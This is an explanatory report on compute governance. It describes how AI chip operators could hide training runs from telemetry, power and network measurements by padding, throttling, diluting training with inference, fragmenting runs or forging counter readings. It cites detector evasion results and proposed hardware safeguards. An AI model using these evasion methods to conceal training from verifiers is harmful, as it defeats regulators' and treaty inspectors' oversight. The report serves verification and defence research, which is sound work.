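# How chip owners could distort hardware measurements to conceal AI training

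## What outsiders can measure on AI chips and what the operator controls

Compute verification means checking from outside what an organisation's AI chips have computed. "Compute" means computing power. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and data centres hold thousands of them. Their two main AI uses are training, which builds or changes a model by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. Governments have begun to attach duties to very large training runs, and some proposed international agreements would restrict or prohibit such runs while allowing inference. Enforcing these rules requires finding out whether a data centre is training a model and how large the run is.

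The operator runs the chips and chooses their workloads. The verifier, who may be a regulator, a cloud provider or a treaty inspector, tries to learn what the chips did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a similar situation and assumes that the operator may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. A good chance of detection can be enough to deter such an operator.

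### Thresholds that rest on developers' own figures

Several AI rules count the arithmetic operations used in training as a rough proxy for a model's likely capability. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks. It must also record how it estimated the figure, either by tracking GPU use or from the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training,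 according to JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53*.

These figures come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK regimes in April 2026 and found no independent technical means of checking a reported figure or detecting an unreported run. Since then, the European Commission has gained the power, in August, to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting transparency laws for frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California lets companies design their own risk management and has them disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies may verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,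 Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December. These powers, laws and proposals concern models, safety practices and paperwork. None of these accounts describes a sensor on the chips, so officials still rely on developers for the operation count.

Operators may report honestly, but a treaty between rivals could hardly depend on their goodwill. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to companies' growing incentives to obscure what they report.

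Measurement is at least plausible because training runs of this size are hard to do with little hardware. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a peak of 312 trillion operations a second for NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU, in the 16-bit number formats common in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 A100s about a year. Newer chips shorten the time, but the work still fills a large building and uses a lot of electricity.

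### One training step and one inference request

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. Training repeats the same step thousands or millions of times. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of training text through the model's layers to produce predictions. During this pass, the arithmetic units are heavily used, power draw is high, and memory fills with intermediate results that the chips will soon need again.

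The backward pass starts from the errors in those predictions and works back through the layers. For each weight, it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Power draw stays high during this pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) stress in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. An operator disguising training can't avoid this extra work, because the model can't learn without gradients.

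In a large run, different chips have by now processed different parts of the batch. During gradient synchronisation they exchange and combine their gradients, so that every copy of the model makes the same change. Traffic between the chips surges. Much of the arithmetic hardware waits, and power falls. (Engineers often overlap part of the exchange with the backward pass, which makes the fall shallower.)

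The optimizer update then changes the weights. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current flowing into a single GPU and identified this quieter phase as the feature that most distinguishes training. Common optimizers also store running averages for every weight, so full training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone.

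Large training runs complete about one step per second, a rate called the iteration cadence. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. This pulse can be strong enough to appear on a meter at the building's supply, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

An inference request has two phases. In the first, prompt processing, the model processes the user's whole text at once, in a short burst of heavy arithmetic and high power. The forward pass in training is the same calculation, so it does little to help a verifier distinguish training from inference. In the second phase, token generation, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip must read the weights from memory again but does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory traffic is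 high and power is lower than in prompt processing. The chip also stores a record of the conversation so far, which grows as the answer lengthens.

Inference has no backward pass, gradients or optimizer update. If the model is too big for one chip, the chips serving it still pass intermediate results to each other, but Shavit notes that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does. The workload is also less regular, because serving systems process many users' requests together and add or drop requests at every step. As the amount of work changes, the variations in power draw spread over many frequencies instead of being concentrated at one.

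### Four places to measure

Each phase leaves physical traces, and a verifier could look for them at several points between the chip and the power grid.

| Place | What it records | Typical sampling | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the chip | How busy the processor and memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic to the host computer | Once a second | Whoever runs the host machine: the operator or, for a rented chip, the cloud provider |
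| Probe on one chip's supply cable | Current flowing into that chip | Millions of times a second | The verifier owns the probe; the operator owns the machine around it |
| Rack or facility power meter | Combined power of everything behind the meter | About ten times a second | The verifier owns the meter; the operator controls everything behind it |
| Tap on the network | Data passing between chips | Varies with the tap | Normally the operator, whose cables and switches carry the data |

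The counters are the least burdensome option. Rahman and Tajdari used nine that come with every recent NVIDIA chip and reveal nothing about the model's weights or training data. Reading them does not noticeably slow the work, whereas one monitoring scheme that reads more detailed performance counters makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. Their weakness is that, on a machine the operator owns, the readings pass through the operator's software before anyone else receives them.

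A probe on the cable avoids that software. It records only current, in very fine detail, but someone has to fit it inside the machine, guard it and do the same for many other chips. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that a realistic agreement would often grant such close access. They expect meters at the rack or building, where one meter covers many chips and the signal is blurred and mixed with other jobs. Network taps could record the gradient exchange directly. Kimpson and colleagues list them among the methods that require trust in hardware the operator controls, although a verifier who installed and sealed its own tap would need less of that trust.

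A cloud provider can also use its billing records, which already show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. Sensors cover only chips that the verifier knows about, so Shavit's scheme includes tracking chips through the supply chain.

### Shaping and forging

An operator who wants to hide training can forge the readings or shape the work. Forging means making a sensor or log report something that did not happen. For example, the operator might invent counter values, or record a genuine inference job and replay its readings while training runs. Shaping means changing the work itself so that an accurate sensor gives a misleading picture, much as a householder might leave the lamps on while away so that a burglar thinks someone is home.

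Forging and shaping require different defences. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving a detector doesn't help if its input is a replay, so defending against forging requires a sensor or data path that the operator cannot alter. A better detector does help against shaping, because the training still leaves traces. Shaping also tends to slow the training or make it less efficient, whereas a forger can train much as before.

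Shaping takes four main forms.

- Padding adds idle time, useless work or useless traffic to change a measured pattern. The holiday lamps are padding. On a chip, it might be a pause of varying length between training steps.
- Throttling runs the chips more slowly, or with pauses, so that they look less busy. Someone who fills a swimming pool through a garden hose over a week never causes a surge at the water company.
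- Interleaving, also called dilution, mixes training with inference or other permitted work on the same chips. An employee who writes a novel between office reports will, at most glances, be writing a report.
- Fragmenting splits one training run into parts that each look small or unrelated. People do the same with cash when they make several deposits below the amount that a bank must report.

An operator can combine these methods, and the categories overlap slightly. A pause may count as padding if it is meant to break up a rhythm, or as throttling if it is meant to lower an average. Energy storage is harder to classify. A battery between the chips and the building's meter changes neither the work nor the meter, but it can smooth out the pulse that the verifier hopes to find. It resembles shaping in that the meter's readings remain accurate.

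### Cloud customers and hardware owners

How much of this an operator can do depends on what it controls. In Rahman and Tajdari's threat model, a cloud customer renting chips controls its own programs but not the hardware, the host's operating system, or the layer that divides machines between customers. The provider acts as verifier and reads the counters itself. So the customer can shape its work in any of the four ways but can't easily forge a reading. Fragmenting suits it particularly well because each provider sees only its own customers, so a run spread over several providers may look modest to each.

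A hardware owner controls the whole software stack, the schedule, the cooling and the power supply on its side of the meter. It can shape the work and, unless the chip itself prevents it, forge counter readings. The verifier is an outsider and has only the instruments that a law or treaty allows it to install. Shavit separates domestic oversight, where a regulator can demand records and seek penalties, from oversight between countries, where the operator may be a government with its own hackers.

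A provider may also need checking. Heim and colleagues observe that several leading AI developers run their own data centres or partner closely with the companies that do. A provider that trains its own models, or profits from a partner's, is a poor choice as the only source of evidence about that training, so a verifier would do better to treat it as a hardware owner.

Tests also differ in how much the operator is assumed to know. For their facility meter, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the meter's specification. This assumption is demanding but sensible, because many officials and contractors would eventually learn the scheme's details.

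### What kind of work, and how much of it

Heim and colleagues name two separate questions for a verifier: what type of workload is it, and how much compute has it consumed? Applying a threshold on training requires both answers, because a company that serves a popular model can pass 10^26 operations in inference without training anything, while a small fine-tuning job is training but may fall far below any legal threshold.

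A detector identifies the kind of work by looking for a pattern, such as the once-a-second pulse or the quiet optimizer update. It can attribute a real pattern to the wrong cause, because other machinery and software also run in cycles. It also doesn't directly count operations.

To check the amount of computation, the verifier compares its measurement with the declared work, meaning the computation that the operator says it is running. Anything executed beyond that is covert compute. Energy is one possible measure, since every operation uses some, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that training must use three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. The factor of three is sound for operations, but it applies to energy only if each operation uses about the same amount of energy. Kimpson and colleagues object that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the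 values being multiplied and the voltage, all of which the operator sets. A given energy total therefore fits a range of workloads. The measured and declared amounts may also count different operations, because a power meter responds to every operation the chip executes, including wasted and repeated ones, while developers often calculate only how many the training method strictly requires.

### Detection rates and the price of hiding

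Judging a detector requires both its detection rate, which is the share of training it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted work it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the verifier decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more training but also causes more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training runs to accept extra false alarms, and a cloud provider with paying customers to want fewer.

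The length of time each judgement covers matters as much as the false-alarm rate. A detector that judges every five minutes makes 288 judgements a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. The verifier needs to combine many short observations into one verdict on a whole day or a whole run, and it should state the error rate for that verdict.

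Detectors also do better on disguises that were used to develop them. Researchers therefore test them on a held-out strategy, a disguise left out of development. This is the closest available approximation of an operator inventing a new disguise. It probably still overstates the detector's performance somewhat, since the same researchers usually devise the held-out disguise and the ones used in development.

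The slowdown caused by a disguise is the extra time the operator needs to process the same amount of training data. Gargiulo and Kulp instead report the percentage drop in training tokens processed per second. If the speed falls by a fraction p, the running time grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so a 50% drop in speed doubles the time and a 75% drop quadruples it.

The learning cost is the extra training data or compute needed to reach the same model quality. A disguise can add to it even when the chips run at full speed, for instance by forcing the run to use an inefficient batch size, so that the model learns less from each token. Any loss of chip speed multiplies the delay, so an operator who needs twice the compute and processes it at half the speed will wait four times as long for the same model, while the sensors keep recording. A company racing its competitors may find this delay unacceptable,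 but a government with spare chips and no deadline might tolerate it.

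## Disguising training in a chip's built-in counters

NVIDIA's GPUs come with counters that data-centre engineers use to spot idle or overheating chips. A verifier can read the same counters with almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari built a detector that uses nine of these counters and tested whether it could recognise training, including training they had deliberately disguised. They assumed the operator couldn't forge the readings, a guarantee that would require protected hardware, so their results cover only attempts to disguise training by changing the workload.

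### What the nine counters record

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time when at least one kernel (a program running on the GPU) was executing. A kernel that occupies a small part of the chip counts as much as one that fills it. Two jobs can therefore both show 100% while doing very different amounts of arithmetic, and an operator can raise the reading with trivial work or lower it with pauses. The memory utilisation counter has the same weakness, because it records the percentage of time the chip was reading or writing memory, regardless of how much data it moved.

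A third counter gives the amount of memory in use, which is usually higher in training.

Power draw follows the chip's arithmetic more closely than utilisation does, but the sensor doesn't record all of it. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), a study of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, found that the sensors on the A100 and its successor, the H100, sample power during only 25% of the running time, so the chip can draw drastically different power in the remaining 75% without affecting the reading. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's stated accuracy of plus or minus 5% applies to two old generations of chips, and the company gives no accuracy figure for the A100's total-energy counter.

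Average power readings may still be fairly reliable. Rahman and Tajdari compared the counter on one desktop GPU with a smart plug at the wall, using 13,571 pairs of readings. During undisguised work, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the plug. The plug also measured power used by the rest of the computer, which the GPU's counter missed. This was 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some disguises, which kept the computer's main processor busy. A verifier with both instruments could treat an unusually large gap between their readings as an extra clue that work was being disguised.

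The temperature counter lags behind power because a chip takes time to warm up and cool down. Two more counters record the processor and memory clock speeds, which fall when the chip reaches a power or heat limit, or when the operator throttles it.

The last two counters record traffic to and from the host computer over a connection called PCIe. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, each reading covers 20 milliseconds. One reading a second therefore covers 2% of the time and will usually miss a short burst of traffic. None of the nine counters records traffic on NVLink, the faster connection that carries much of the gradient synchronisation between GPUs in one server.

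### How a random forest reaches a verdict

A single reading, or even an average, is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, in 286 configurations that involved no training. In 101 of them, the intensity fell within the range typical of training. Prompt processing by language models matched training almost exactly in some cases. The detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

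It divides each recording into overlapping windows. In the main results, each window lasts 30 seconds and a new one starts every 15 seconds. For each window, software calculates 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each counter, such as its average, spread and extremes. The rest describe patterns, including whether power has a regular rhythm, how quickly memory fills, how closely readings resemble those from a few seconds earlier, and how much of the time the chip is idle.

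A random forest of 400 decision trees uses the features to classify each window as training or not. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount, that ends in a vote for or against training. Software chooses the tests from labelled examples and builds each tree from a different random selection of examples and features, so that the trees tend to make different mistakes. The combined votes give the window's score.

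For real deployments, Rahman and Tajdari propose using two forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to classify the work as AI or not. If it is AI, the second uses rhythms and proportions, but not the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, to classify it as training or inference. An operator who only holds the power at a level typical of inference therefore gains little.

### Accuracy across the whole collection

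Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre processor. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 were idle chips or other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes of GPU time per run, whereas a frontier training run lasts weeks or months.

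Across the collection, the detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed accuracy. Each test used runs the detector hadn't seen, but the examples it learned from could include other runs with the same disguise, so the 98.2% mostly describes performance on familiar disguises.

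The detector also worked well on GPU models it hadn't been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It was 100% accurate on eight of the nine and at least 99.4% accurate on the B200. A detector trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse, and its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%. A verifier should therefore collect examples from a variety of chips, although it may not need every model.

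A smaller study at the same 2026 machine-learning conference, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, suggests that the patterns also carry over between families of language models. It used power readings from one GPU and fitted a detector only to training runs of Llama, Meta's family. The detector placed training runs of Qwen, Alibaba's family, close to the Llama examples and placed inference farther away. However, it also placed training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, far from the examples, and training of BERT, an older kind of language model, near the boundary. Such a detector could help confirm that a declared Llama-like run is what the operator says it is. It would be less suitable for finding covert training, since an operator could escape it by training a sufficiently different model.

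### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises over five rounds. In each round, they devised ways to evade the current detector, then retrained it on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise, each a group of variations on the same idea. They also left each family out of the detector's training in turn and tested the detector on it.

| Round | Type of disguise | Detection before retraining | After retraining on the same disguise | With the disguise held out |
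|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory; imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference, including dilution | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combined methods and idle padding | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading or staggering the work across chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
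| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The ranges run from the disguise that was hardest to detect in each round to the easiest. "Before retraining" refers to the detector from the previous round or, in round 1, to a detector trained only on undisguised work. In round 2, a detector trained without any disguised work did even worse, with a detection rate as low as 0%.

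A disguise stopped working once the detector had examples of it. The held-out results average 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds, or 92.2% including the two from round 5. Five families fell below 90%, including both from round 5. The other three were training at low utilisation (59%), a feedback controller that regulates how busy the chip looks (80%), and dilution with inference (87%).

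Low-utilisation training is a form of throttling, so it takes the operator longer. Rahman and Tajdari did not report how much each disguise slowed the training, which makes it hard to judge from their detection rates how well the detector would deter operators. A disguise that evades the detector 41% of the time is a much more serious problem if it adds a week to a run than if it adds three years.

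The multi-GPU results matter more for legal thresholds, because no single chip can complete a frontier-scale run. Rahman and Tajdari tried four disguises on servers with up to eight data-centre GPUs, and the detector found at least 99.6% of the training in the held-out tests. They attribute this result partly to recognisable NVLink traffic. The nine counters don't include NVLink, so the detector must have picked up the traffic's side effects, such as changes in power and utilisation while the chips exchanged data. Coordinated training makes each chip wait for the others, and an operator has to hide that pattern on every chip at once.

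Rahman and Tajdari tested eight GPUs in one server, and their results may not hold for thousands in a data centre. They expect large training runs to remain distinctive because the chips must communicate so much, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their disguises also used standard training software. A government or a leading AI company could write its own kernels and control the chip's activity much more finely.

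### The features that held up

After round 3, Rahman and Tajdari added features to the detector based on total energy use and on how closely power and memory use rise and fall together. After round 5, they added measures of how quickly memory use grows at the start of a job and of when it levels off, because one disguise had hidden that growth from the earlier detector.

These features are useful because they reflect the extra arithmetic and memory that the backward pass requires, which the operator can't avoid. Utilisation depends much more on how the operator schedules the work.

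The energy feature is limited because the counters don't show how many tokens the chip has processed, and a chip that spends an hour on prompt processing may use as much energy as one that spends the hour training. Energy is strong evidence only when the verifier has an independent measure of the declared work.

It is also hard to tell how much the new features contributed by themselves. In round 5, for example, Rahman and Tajdari also gave the detector examples of the new disguises and more recordings of ordinary inference by large language models on data-centre chips. Some of the improvement probably came from these extra examples.

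### Operators who know the detector

In round 5, the evader could study how the detector worked and design training around its weaknesses. The most successful disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. After retraining on other round 5 disguises, the detector found 87% of disguised full-model training and 43% of disguised LoRA training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the existing model and trains a small set of added weights, so each optimizer update is brief and easier to hide among inference.

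Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the detector. That seems fair for a cloud provider monitoring its customers, because the provider can keep its detector private and change it without notice. In a treaty between rival states, however, each side would want to inspect the detector before accepting it, to make sure that it didn't collect secrets or produce false accusations. The normal assumption should then be that the operator knows the detector without having to steal it.

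The detection rate under a treaty may be lower than 43%. That figure comes from disguises designed against the round 4 detector and tested on its retrained successor. A treaty party would know the detector currently in use, so the detection rate before retraining, as low as 6%, is the closer comparison. The verifier could retrain again, but it might have to disclose the new version too, and the operator could then adapt. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds to find out whether the detector gradually becomes harder to beat or whether an informed evader can always win. They did not test multi-GPU disguises designed with inside knowledge of the detector, which is the case that would matter most for a treaty.

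One possible remedy is to publish the detector but keep the sampling schedule secret. Both sides would agree on the counters, the features and the method of calculation, but the verifier would examine moments chosen at random for each audit. This should help against disguises that depend on knowing when a measurement begins and ends. Reading the counters adds so little overhead that the verifier could even record everything and choose the measurement windows afterwards.

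Secret timing would help less against LoRA diluted with a lot of inference, because most windows would contain very little training whenever they began. It also depends on the hardware, because if the readings pass through the operator's software, the operator can see when the verifier asks for them. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test a secret schedule, so its effect on the 6% and 43% figures is unknown.

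### How much interleaving costs

An operator who disguises training by interleaving it with inference has less compute left for training. As a rough calculation, suppose an inference batch uses one unit of compute and a training batch of the same size uses three. If the operator runs N inference batches for every training batch, training gets 3/(3 + N) of the compute.

Rahman and Tajdari tested four levels of dilution. The table applies the formula to each, for a run that would take 100 days undisguised.

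| Inference batches per training batch | Share of compute left for training | Length of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 167 days |
| 5 | 38% | 267 days |
| 10 | 23% | 433 days |
| 20 | 13% | 767 days |

The operator could still finish in the original 100 days by using more chips, but at the highest level it would need nearly eight times as many. That would be very expensive for a frontier run and might itself draw attention.

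The formula counts operations, so it may understate the time lost. Token generation leaves much of the arithmetic hardware idle while data arrives from memory, so the same number of operations takes longer than in training. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested moderate dilution of full-model training, the four models for which they list results lost 48% to 56% of their training speed, about what the formula predicts for three or four inference batches per training batch. Diluted LoRA was 34% to 69% slower than ordinary full-model training. Their current probe detected nearly all of the diluted full-model training but was less reliable at detecting diluted LoRA.

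These calculations treat the inference as waste. If it serves paying customers, the operator loses much less. Companies buy enough chips for their busiest moments, so many chips are partly idle the rest of the day. In *DeltaServe*, Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that average demand for a commercial coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix used about 60% of the available capacity. They built a system that uses the spare capacity for LoRA training and pauses the training when customers need the chips. It met all of the service's response-time targets and, without extra hardware, completed about 39% more training than a setup that reserved a separate GPU for training.

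A 60–40 split between inference and training is close to the table's second row. A company with this pattern of demand loses little from the 167 extra days that this dilution adds, because it would have run the inference anyway and left the spare capacity unused. It still needs enough spare chips to finish the training in a reasonable time.

Honest companies may also mix inference with small training updates to save money, so a chip that alternates between the two is not clear evidence of concealment. Mixing suits LoRA because training and inference share one copy of the frozen model. Training a large model from scratch is much harder to fit into the gaps because it needs several times as much memory and constant communication with other chips. Spare capacity therefore makes it easy to hide the adaptation of an existing model, but is less useful for hiding the training of a new frontier model.

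### False alarms on thousands of honest chips

A 3% false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. If the verifier checks one 30-second window from each of 10,000 chips, all doing permitted work, it should expect about 306 false alarms. Checking all 2,880 non-overlapping windows from each chip in a day would produce roughly 880,000.

The value of an alarm also depends on how common covert training is. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips are training. At the detection rate for the whole collection, one check would flag about 99 of them and 303 of the other chips, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. If the 100 chips used a disguise that the detector caught 43% of the time, the proportion would fall to about one in eight.

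Combining a whole day's windows could help a lot. If errors were independent, an honest chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day and would almost never produce 300. A chip running covert training that the detector flagged 43% of the time would produce more than 1,200 alarms. Even the weakest held-out result in Rahman and Tajdari's study would then support a confident verdict by the end of the day.

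However, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. In the worst case, the same 3% of honest workloads would trigger the detector all day, leaving 300 of the 10,000 chips under permanent suspicion. Similarly, a disguise that works in one window may work in all of them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found clustered errors when testing a published detector that reads a current probe. The version trained to resist disguises labelled every window of declared prompt processing as training.

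Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows look wrong. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, mostly idling, on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although one event is very weak evidence of the true rate. Kimpson proposes treating an alarm the way nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to investigate that doesn't by itself prove a violation. The verifier would need enough inspectors and a quick way to clear honest operators, such as asking them to repeat the declared job under observation.

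The 3% figure may not apply to commercial data centres. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their collection lacks inference serving many users at once, which is the main permitted activity at many AI facilities. A verifier would need to measure false alarms on this kind of inference before choosing a threshold. It should also report them by type of workload, because an average can hide a type of job that the detector always misclassifies.

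### Reinforcement learning resembles inference without a disguise

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the weights to make successful ones more likely. Developers use it heavily to teach models to reason and write code. Producing the attempts, called rollouts, is inference, because the chips generate text token by token and run no backward pass or optimizer update until the scoring is complete.

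Rollouts take up much of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time. In the paper's own tests, which involved shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of rollouts for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. A detector using 30-second windows could therefore examine 30 or more in a row that contain no gradient computation.

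Some developers place rollouts on separate chips. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on JetBrains' coding model, describes a small group of machines that updates the weights and a larger group that only generates text. *ROSE* (2026) runs rollouts on GPUs that normally serve customers, which may be in a different data centre from the training machines. Even a perfect gradient detector would correctly classify the work on those GPUs as inference, so the operator wouldn't need to alter the workload or falsify a reading.

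How much a verifier would miss depends on whether it counts operations or time. Updating the model on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. If the developer trains once on every token it generates, rollouts account for only about a quarter of the operations, even when they take most of the time. They can take that long because generation uses the arithmetic hardware inefficiently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for initial training. The rollouts' share of operations rises when developers discard many attempts or use other models to score them.

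A verifier who found every update but ignored the rollouts might therefore underestimate the operations by a quarter or more. The updates could also be harder to find than usual, because they may run on only a small group of chips, where an operator could accept a disguise with high overhead.

None of the tests described here lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs cover conventional training and LoRA, as do the current-probe recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* compares conventional training with inference. This omission is serious because the later stages of training now use so much compute. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reports that additional training and reinforcement learning account for 85% of the compute used for its Composer 2.5 model. California's threshold includes this work,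 even though much of it would resemble inference in a detector's measurements.

Rollouts differ from serving customers in ways that a future detector might use. In the simplest arrangement, a batch starts together and most answers finish early, leaving some chips idle while the longest ones continue, whereas customers' requests arrive and finish at different times. The rollout chips also need new weights after each update. A full copy of a 32-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 2.6 seconds to send at 200 gigabits a second and 51 seconds at 10 gigabits a second. A transfer of that size every 15 minutes would be unusual for a chip serving a finished model.

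Developers already blur some of these differences for commercial reasons, for instance by overlapping rollouts with updates so that fewer chips sit idle. Ansari warns that as training and inference become more alike, the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. For reinforcement learning, a verifier may have to find out where the generated text goes, which no counter on the chip records.

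## Falsified readings and tests that do not rely on the chip's own sensors

The detection rates for the built-in counters hold only if the readings are true. An owner who controls the machine's software could easily forge them, so the long delays from dilution and throttling deter only operators who can't forge the readings.

Rahman and Tajdari say their results apply to hardware owners only if the owner can't disable or alter the counters and can't feed artificial readings into the verifier's system. Software alone can't guarantee either condition, because the owner can replace the software.

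### Three protections for counter readings

Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that a working system would need. The first is a tamper-resistant way to read the counters. The monitoring program would collect the values from a protected part of the GPU, or through firmware (low-level software built into the chip) whose origin the chip has checked. Otherwise, the owner could change a value before the program received it.

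To protect readings on their way to the verifier, the chip would sign each one with a secret key stored in its hardware, so any later change would invalidate the signature. The chip's owner could still replay an old reading, because its signature would remain valid. To prevent this, the verifier would send a new random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the chip would sign the nonce together with the reading. The verifier could then reject any reading signed with an earlier nonce.

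The monitoring software also needs protection, because an owner could swap the detector for one that labels every workload as inference. Secure boot makes a device check a program's signature before running it. Attestation gives the verifier a signed statement of which software the device loaded.

A chip owner could still forge readings if a system had only one or two of these protections. For example, a valid signature on a false reading shows only that nobody changed the reading after the chip signed it.

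| Protection | Available on current NVIDIA data-centre chips | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant reading | Secure boot for the chip's firmware | A protected route from the counters to the verifier's program |
| Signed and fresh telemetry | Built-in keys that sign reports about the chip's software | Signed counter readings, each with a new nonce |
| Verified monitoring software | Attestation of the software loaded at launch | A detector that the owner must run and cannot replace |

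The basic parts already exist. Ansari cites a RAND report that describes secure boot, attestation and keys fused into the GPU during manufacture, but concludes that attesting workloads for governance still requires research and development.

NVIDIA has extended these features quickly. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) three-part report for the British research funder ARIA described an early version that worked only within a single server. By August 2026, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the system could also encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. However, its attestation covers the software a machine loads at launch, while a verifier needs to know what the counters recorded over the following weeks.

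NVIDIA's system also has a different purpose. It protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, whereas a verifier needs to protect measurements from an owner who may also be the customer. Petrie and Aarne point out that such an owner can run other software without monitoring. The verifier would therefore have to demand reports from every registered chip and treat a missing report as a reason to investigate.

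Monfared, Ganji and colleagues are more pessimistic about current hardware in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). They write that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that software with enough privileges on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its system is meant to withstand. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a valid attestation may not even come from the machine the verifier is connected to.

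Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. A government with unrestricted access to its own chips is a much harder case. Kimpson found that even a current probe belonging to the verifier can miss hidden training, without raising any alarm, if the operator was secretly training while the verifier recorded examples of permitted work.

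### A separate processor that watches the data path

Petrie and Aarne propose a more secure design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It adds a small, separate computer called the guarantee processor to an AI chip or group of chips and encloses them all in a casing that reveals or responds to tampering. The guarantee processor measures the chip's activity, checks it against an agreed rule and issues a signed certificate if the operator has complied. The operator doesn't have to show anyone the model or its training data.

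A guarantee processor can be much simpler than a GPU, which makes it easier to trust. Its designers could publish the full design without revealing a chip company's secrets, and rival governments could compare it with scans of randomly selected processors.

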